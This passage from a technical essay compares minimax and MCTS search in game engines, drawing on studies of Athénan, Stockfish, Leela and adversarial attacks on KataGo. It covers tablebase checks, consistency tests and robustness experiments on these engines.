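*Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) extended the comparison to 22 games, including chess, Chinese chess and Go on a small board. Each search played each game about 2,700 times against the same opponent, an unbounded minimax program. Cohen-Solal repeated the matches with different pairs of learned evaluators so that the result would not depend on one network. The table gives his scores as shares of the available points.

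| Search | All games, 10 seconds per move | All games, 1 second per move | Chess, 1 second per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded minimax, safe decision | 38.5% | 30.7% | 19% |
| Unbounded minimax | 32.9% | 28.2% | 16.5% |
| Alpha-beta | 22.8% | 19.2% | 8.5% |
| MCTS with learned values | 11.3% | 10.8% | 6% |
| MCTS with random playouts | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0% |

All the scores are below 50% because the opponent could evaluate several positions at once on its GPU and the searches in the table could not. Cohen-Solal calls this technique child batching, and it evaluates all the moves from one position together. He left it out of the searches in the table because MCTS can't use it, since MCTS never needs all those evaluations at the same moment.

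In a second round, the minimax searches also used batching. With 10 seconds per move, the safe version of unbounded minimax was best in 17 of the 22 games. In chess, however, the best was an alpha-beta search that considered only the few moves an earlier, shallower search had rated highest. It scored 57%, compared with 51.5% for safe unbounded minimax and 32% for ordinary alpha-beta. Restricting the moves this way is similar to Stockfish's late move pruning but cruder, and it nearly doubled alpha-beta's score without changing the evaluator or the backup rule.

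Unbounded minimax outperformed MCTS by a large margin across very different games, but the MCTS in this comparison had no move suggestions. Cohen-Solal acknowledges that the comparison excludes AlphaZero's own search, which needs suggestions that his networks don't produce. In the Gomoku results, poorer suggestions alone lowered MCTS's rating by about 150 Elo points, and having none would presumably lower it more.

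His evaluators also came from a training method based on minimax. A network may suit the search that generated its training data, just as Fishtest selects networks that suit Stockfish's search. A fairer test would run each search with networks from both minimax-based and averaging-based training, and would include learned move suggestions.

Cohen-Solal wrote or co-wrote all of these studies of unbounded minimax, and he and Cazenave implemented most of the searches themselves. Their programs for the 2021 paper were in Python, apart from Polygames. An independent group might tune MCTS better or choose different games, though this is no reason to dismiss the results. Jin and colleagues, who are independent of Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, also found minimax stronger, though with a different search and a large difference in speed.

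### Training with minimax or with averages

Averaging might help in training even if an engine can play without it. Athénan, Cohen-Solal's game-playing system, uses it in neither. It plays with unbounded minimax and trains with a variant called Descent, which follows the best-looking line to the end of the game before it updates the values. The network then learns the minimax value of every position in the search tree. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, learns only from positions that occurred in its games, with the final result as the target.

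Cohen-Solal and Cazenave trained networks with Descent and Polygames on Hex for 30 days per run, testing them about every two days in 600 games against Mohex. Descent did much better, although Polygames had evaluated three times as many positions. In six-day runs on Breakthrough and 8 × 8 Othello, Descent's network from the first day, and each later one, won all 400 of its games against the Polygames network from the sixth day.

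A result that extreme suggests Polygames had learned very little on one GPU. Its tournament networks, trained with at least a hundred times the hardware, were far stronger. Against them, with 1.5 seconds per move, Descent's networks from the fifth day won 66% of games in Breakthrough but only 22% in 10 × 10 Othello. The experiments show that training with minimax can be very efficient with limited computing resources. They provide much less evidence about how the two methods compare when both have the resources DeepMind used.

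In *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (Cohen-Solal, 2026), Athénan's author says that it trains "at least thirty times faster" than AlphaZero for practical training times. The figure comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers. Results at the Computer Olympiad provide some independent support. Athénan has won 57 gold medals there since 2020 and has beaten several programs based on the AlphaZero model. The teams bring their own programs and networks, so these results, like those of TCEC, compare complete systems.

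Descent differs from AlphaZero's training in its backup rule, its targets, the number of positions it learns from and its lack of move suggestions, so minimax may not account for most of its advantage. Cohen-Solal had separated two of these factors in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020). He trained programs with either MCTS or alpha-beta and varied what the network learned. The table gives the win rates of the resulting programs, with MCTS first.

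| What the network learned | Othello | Hex | Clobber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search values of all positions in the tree | 48.8% / 55.4% | 45.1% / 79.8% | 41.5% / 62.5% |
| Search values of the positions in the game | 51.0% / 31.9% | 79.8% / 44.1% | 50.0% / 45.5% |
| Final results | 52.9% / 43.7% | 29.8% / 27.8% | 45.7% / 49.8% |

In Othello, Hex and Clobber, alpha-beta trained the network better when it learned from the whole tree, and MCTS trained it better when it learned only from the positions in the game. One possible reason is that most positions in an MCTS tree have very few visits, so their averages contain hardly more information than the network's own scores, whereas the root's average draws on the whole search. When the network learned from final results, as in AlphaZero, MCTS was clearly ahead in Othello, slightly ahead in Hex and behind in Clobber.

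## Errors that remain and attempts to exploit engines

Match results don't show how far Stockfish's own search, or an opponent, can exploit its evaluator's errors. Researchers have looked for errors more directly by checking engines against exact endgame results, giving them a puzzle with a known solution, and having them score pairs of positions that must be equally good. In Go, researchers have also trained programs solely to beat one engine.

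### Checking moves against exact results

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), Sadmine, Husna and Müller of the University of Alberta compared Stockfish 15.1 and Leela with tablebases in 17 endings of three to five pieces. They generated every position in the smaller endings and a 1% sample of the five-piece ones, over 18 million in total. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

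They first tested each engine's network without search. Leela's network proposes moves directly, but Stockfish's does not, so its moves presumably came from scoring the position after each legal move. The table gives the share of positions in which each engine made a mistake.

| Ending | Correct result | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | Win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Rook against pawn | Win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
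| Rook against pawn | Draw | 4.12% | 3.14% |
| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Win | 4.34% | 3.36% |
| All endings tested | Win | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All endings tested | Draw | 1.67% | 1.07% |

Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 positions per move on the cases in the first four rows, where the two had clearly differed. Both made significantly fewer mistakes, and the gap narrowed, though Leela stayed ahead. The improvement suggests that Stockfish's search does not mainly find positions that its network overrates, because in that case searching 400 positions should have made its moves worse.

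Leela's lead is weak evidence about the two kinds of search, because 400 positions is a substantial search for Leela but a tiny one for Stockfish. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that Stockfish 15.1 needed about 81,000 positions per move to match Leela's strength with 400. Sadmine and colleagues also set Stockfish to 2850 Elo, the highest value its rating option offered. That option is designed to weaken the engine, so if it was active, some of the mistakes may not have come from the network.

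With queen and rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the winning positions where Stockfish went wrong, compared with 57.5% of those where it chose correctly. With a rook against a pawn, the pattern reversed, and the pawn was under attack in 10% of the positions Stockfish got wrong and 29% of those it got right. The network's errors thus depend partly on the type of position, which makes them harder for any search to cancel. They matter little in ordinary games, since adding tablebases now gains Stockfish only about one Elo point.

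### A win that looks like a loss

In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) tested Stockfish 14 and Leela on Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame study that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White can force mate, but is already behind in material and on the third move has to give check with a bishop and let Black capture a knight.

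The original puzzle has a flaw that lets Black escape the mate, although White still wins. On this version, Stockfish at depth 30 scored the move it ranked best for White at −3.62 pawns and did not list the winning move among its top five. At depth 39 it scored the winning move at +5.44. On a corrected version, it found the forced mate, which is only 29 plies long, at about depth 40, after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to Stockfish's selective search, which probably put the bishop check near the end of the move list and searched it less deeply.

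Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. Of those positions, 92% followed one losing knight capture and only 0.36% followed the winning first move. Its network had given the capture about twice the probability of the winning move. Once Leela evaluated every move as losing, its search also favored the one predicted to prolong the game most.

Stockfish and Leela search positions at very different speeds, so Maharaj and colleagues compared them at their speeds from a 2021 TCEC Cup final, about 150 million positions a second for Stockfish and 140,000 for Leela. At those speeds, Stockfish's search would take 13 seconds and Leela's seven minutes. After Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for them, Leela found the mate in about 5.5 million positions and Stockfish in about 500 million. At the TCEC speeds, these searches would take Leela 39 seconds and Stockfish three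 seconds.

This is one unusual position, and Leela's networks have improved greatly since 2022. The puzzle also tests whether a search can recover from underrating a move, while the AlphaZero argument is mainly about moves that the evaluator overrates. The puzzle does show that an averaging search, like a pruned minimax search, can miss a win by searching too little after a move that looks bad. But Leela failed mostly because of where it searched, so the puzzle is weak evidence about averaging itself.

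### The small network and fortresses

In 2024, Stockfish's developers deliberately added a less accurate evaluator, the small second network, which the Stockfish 16.1 announcement describes as a quick way to evaluate easily decided positions. This seemed sensible because an exact score rarely matters when one side is a queen ahead, and the time saved allows a deeper search.

A large material difference does not always decide the game. A series of captures could also move a position from the large network to the small one, so the search was comparing scores from two evaluators of different quality. The optimizer's curse does most harm in that situation. If the small network scored a drawn position as winning, the search could give up a real advantage to reach it. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happened.

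According to the Stockfish 19 announcement, removing the small network made the engine stronger in positions where that network had underperformed. The engine still did slightly worse in test games without it, so those positions evidently arose too rarely, or decided too few games, to make up for the time the small network had saved.

The remaining errors seem to have included misjudged fortresses, positions that stay drawn despite one side's extra material. For example, Black's king is on a8, and White has an a-pawn and a bishop that moves only on dark squares. The pawn must promote on a8, a light square, so the bishop can't help drive the king away. With so few pieces, a tablebase gives the correct result. If the board also contains several pawns that block each other, the engine has to rely on its network and search.

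If the network overrates every position in such a fortress, deeper search and averaging may both fail to expose the error for dozens of moves, and correction history only reduces it. This is the most persistent form of exploitation by search, and it comes from an error shared across positions rather than the scattered errors in the AlphaZero argument.

### How an adversary beat KataGo

An opponent might also aim for fortresses. The clearest evidence of what a determined opponent can do comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned what worked against KataGo in particular. Training began with early versions of KataGo and, as the adversary improved, moved to stronger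 versions and then to versions with more search.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the restricted program, which led to the circular groups. The table shows this second adversary's results against the ordinary version of KataGo.

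| KataGo's search cycles per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

KataGo is already far stronger than any human at 4,096 cycles. Ten million cycles take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search did help, but the adversary still won more often than not. (With only 50 games, its true win rate at 10 million cycles could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

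In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected this only one move before the adversary captured the group. Its network gave wrong scores to the current position and to nearly all the positions its search reached, so averaging millions of scores did not remove the error. Wang and colleagues did not test the same network under minimax, so the experiment does not show that minimax would have done better. It would have compared the same wrong scores, though a faster or deeper search might have found the capture earlier.

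The adversary lost even to human amateurs, but a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games. Playing online without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. So a serious and fairly simple weakness can remain undiscovered through years of heavy public use.

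### Defenses that failed against new attacks

KataGo's developer began training it against the circular groups in December 2022. A small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, started from positions that contained them. The original adversary soon won almost no games against the new networks. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against one of these networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 cycles.

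In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defense on later KataGo networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training a KataGo network to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved network. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board step by step, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. All three programs lost many games to newly trained adversaries, even with 65,536 search cycles per move.

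| Defense | New adversary's wins at 65,536 cycles |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on circular groups, network of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

Training the adversary in the second row took 26% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Training another adversary took less than 5%, and it won 81% of its games against the same program at 512 cycles but only 4% at 4,096. The defenses made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Most of the successful attacks still used some form of circular group, although humans easily recognise the new forms.

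Tseng and colleagues found one attack that doesn't use a circular group. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 cycles, but did worse against deeper searches.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that evaluate positions as it does, so it may never build the shapes that would expose its errors. Much of Stockfish's training data comes from Leela's self-play, so if they are right, Stockfish could have similar weaknesses, and Fishtest would be unlikely to expose them.

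### What researchers have tried on Stockfish

A literature search found no comparable attack on Stockfish using a program trained solely to beat it, though one may exist. Researchers have instead tested whether Stockfish scores positions consistently. If two positions must have the same value and the engine scores them differently, at least one score is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct value.

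Fluri and colleagues ran four such checks on Stockfish 15.1. They swapped the colours and turned the board around, played the engine's recommended move, played the only legal move, or rotated and reflected positions without pawns or castling rights. The first three checks used middlegame positions from master-level games, and the last used random positions with eight pieces. They converted all scores to a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

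Stockfish 15.1 could still use its old handcrafted evaluator, which was also tested. The table shows how often the two scores differed by more than 0.5. The handcrafted version needed to search about 4.1 million positions per move to match the strength of the network version searching 81,000.

| Check | Network, 81,000 positions | Handcrafted, 81,000 positions | Handcrafted, 4.1 million positions |
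|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the colours | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Play the recommended move | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Rotate or reflect the board | 1.8% | 6.9% | 0.4% |

Comparing the first two columns bears on the AlphaZero argument. If minimax often carried a network's spurious errors to the root, the network version should give more inconsistent root scores than the handcrafted one when both search the same number of positions. It gave about as many in two checks and far fewer in the other two. Inconsistency measures error only indirectly, but the result is hard to reconcile with a serious problem of this kind. The third column suggests that a larger search removes many inconsistencies.

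Leela, searching 400 positions, had differences this large in at most 0.09% of cases in any check. Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing this rate directly with Stockfish's, because the same disagreement can look larger for Stockfish. Stockfish's conversion formula gives a certain win once its advantage is large enough, whereas Leela gives one only when it has found a forced mate. Leela's lower rate therefore doesn't establish that averaging is more consistent.

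They also searched for larger inconsistencies with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions where the inconsistencies were largest. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. This search was closer to a real attack, but they ran it only against Leela.

*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) examines why Stockfish's scores change when a position is mirrored. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish 15 at depth 20 gave one side a lead of 0.66 pawns, but 2.17 pawns when the colours were swapped. By depth 25 the two scores were similar. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, every such disagreement disappeared once the search was deep enough. Among 21,000 positions from Lichess games, differences of more than 0.30 pawns were rare at depth 20.

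Martin and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves. Mirroring the board changes that order, which changes what the search prunes. When they modified the engine to use matching orders, 95% of the disagreements on random positions and 64% of those on Lichess positions disappeared at depth 10. At depth 20, the same change eliminated only 10% of the disagreements on random positions and 5% of those on Lichess positions, though about half of the disagreements became very small.

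They call this behaviour a feature rather than a bug, because enforcing a consistent order would slow the engine without making it stronger. That is reasonable, but one of the two scores is still wrong. The network gives a position the same score when the colours are swapped, because Stockfish builds both sides' accumulators from the same weights. These inconsistencies therefore come from the search, not from taking the maximum of erratic evaluations.

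Consistency checks also miss the errors that matter most for an attack. If Stockfish scores a fortress as winning for White, it will probably score the mirrored fortress as winning for Black, so the two wrong scores will agree. KataGo could likewise misevaluate a circular group and its mirror image in the same way.

A program's playing strength also doesn't reliably predict how well it would withstand such an attack. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) tested several Go programs on slightly altered positions. Finding a position that the program misjudged took 40 tries for CGI and 11,108 for ELF, and stronger programs were not always harder to fool. Stockfish's record comes from tournaments and billions of test games, in which its opponents were trying to play good chess. Nobody appears to have spent a fraction of Stockfish's training budget on searching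 for one way to beat it.

### Would chess be harder to attack?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. No experiment seems to have compared them directly with chess engines, so any explanation of a difference between the games is conjecture.

One possible reason is that the attacker has to survive until the trap works. The Go adversary could play badly over much of the board and make up for it by capturing one huge group. In chess, several poor moves usually lose material or allow checkmate within a few turns, so an attacker preparing a slow trap against a strong engine would probably have to play most of the game at a high level.

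Search depth may also make Stockfish harder to exploit than KataGo. Chess has far fewer legal moves than Go, and many of its decisive threats involve captures and checks, which Stockfish searches especially deeply. An attacker gains little from an error if the search reaches its consequences several moves in advance. KataGo's search often did not find the capture of its group until the adversary was about to make it. Deep search would help Stockfish less in quiet positions where nothing happens for thirty moves, such as fortresses.

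A fortress normally gives the attacker only a draw. To win, the attacker would need to reach a position that Stockfish considers safe but that is actually losing for it, and then convert it against excellent defence. A high win rate like the one against KataGo therefore seems unlikely. Still, a weak player who could reliably draw with Stockfish would have found a serious flaw, so draws should count as successes when the attacker would otherwise lose.

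Training the attacker would also be harder. KataGo's network proposes moves, so the Go adversary could use it to predict KataGo's replies with little computation. Stockfish's network only scores positions, so an attacker would have to run at least a small Stockfish search to predict each reply. An attack therefore takes more computation to develop, but the engine is no more robust.

Stockfish may be easier to attack in one respect, because with a single processor thread and a fixed search limit it always makes the same move in the same position. Martin and colleagues confirmed this by repeating their tests. An attacker who won one game under these conditions could repeat the moves and win every time. In tournaments, Stockfish uses many threads and a clock, which make its moves vary, so an attacker would need a method that works against different replies.

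Researchers could first attack a Stockfish limited to a few thousand positions per move, then gradually raise the limit, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. They could also attack the same Stockfish network under an averaging search of equal strength, to test whether the backup rule affects how well the engine resists a determined opponent.
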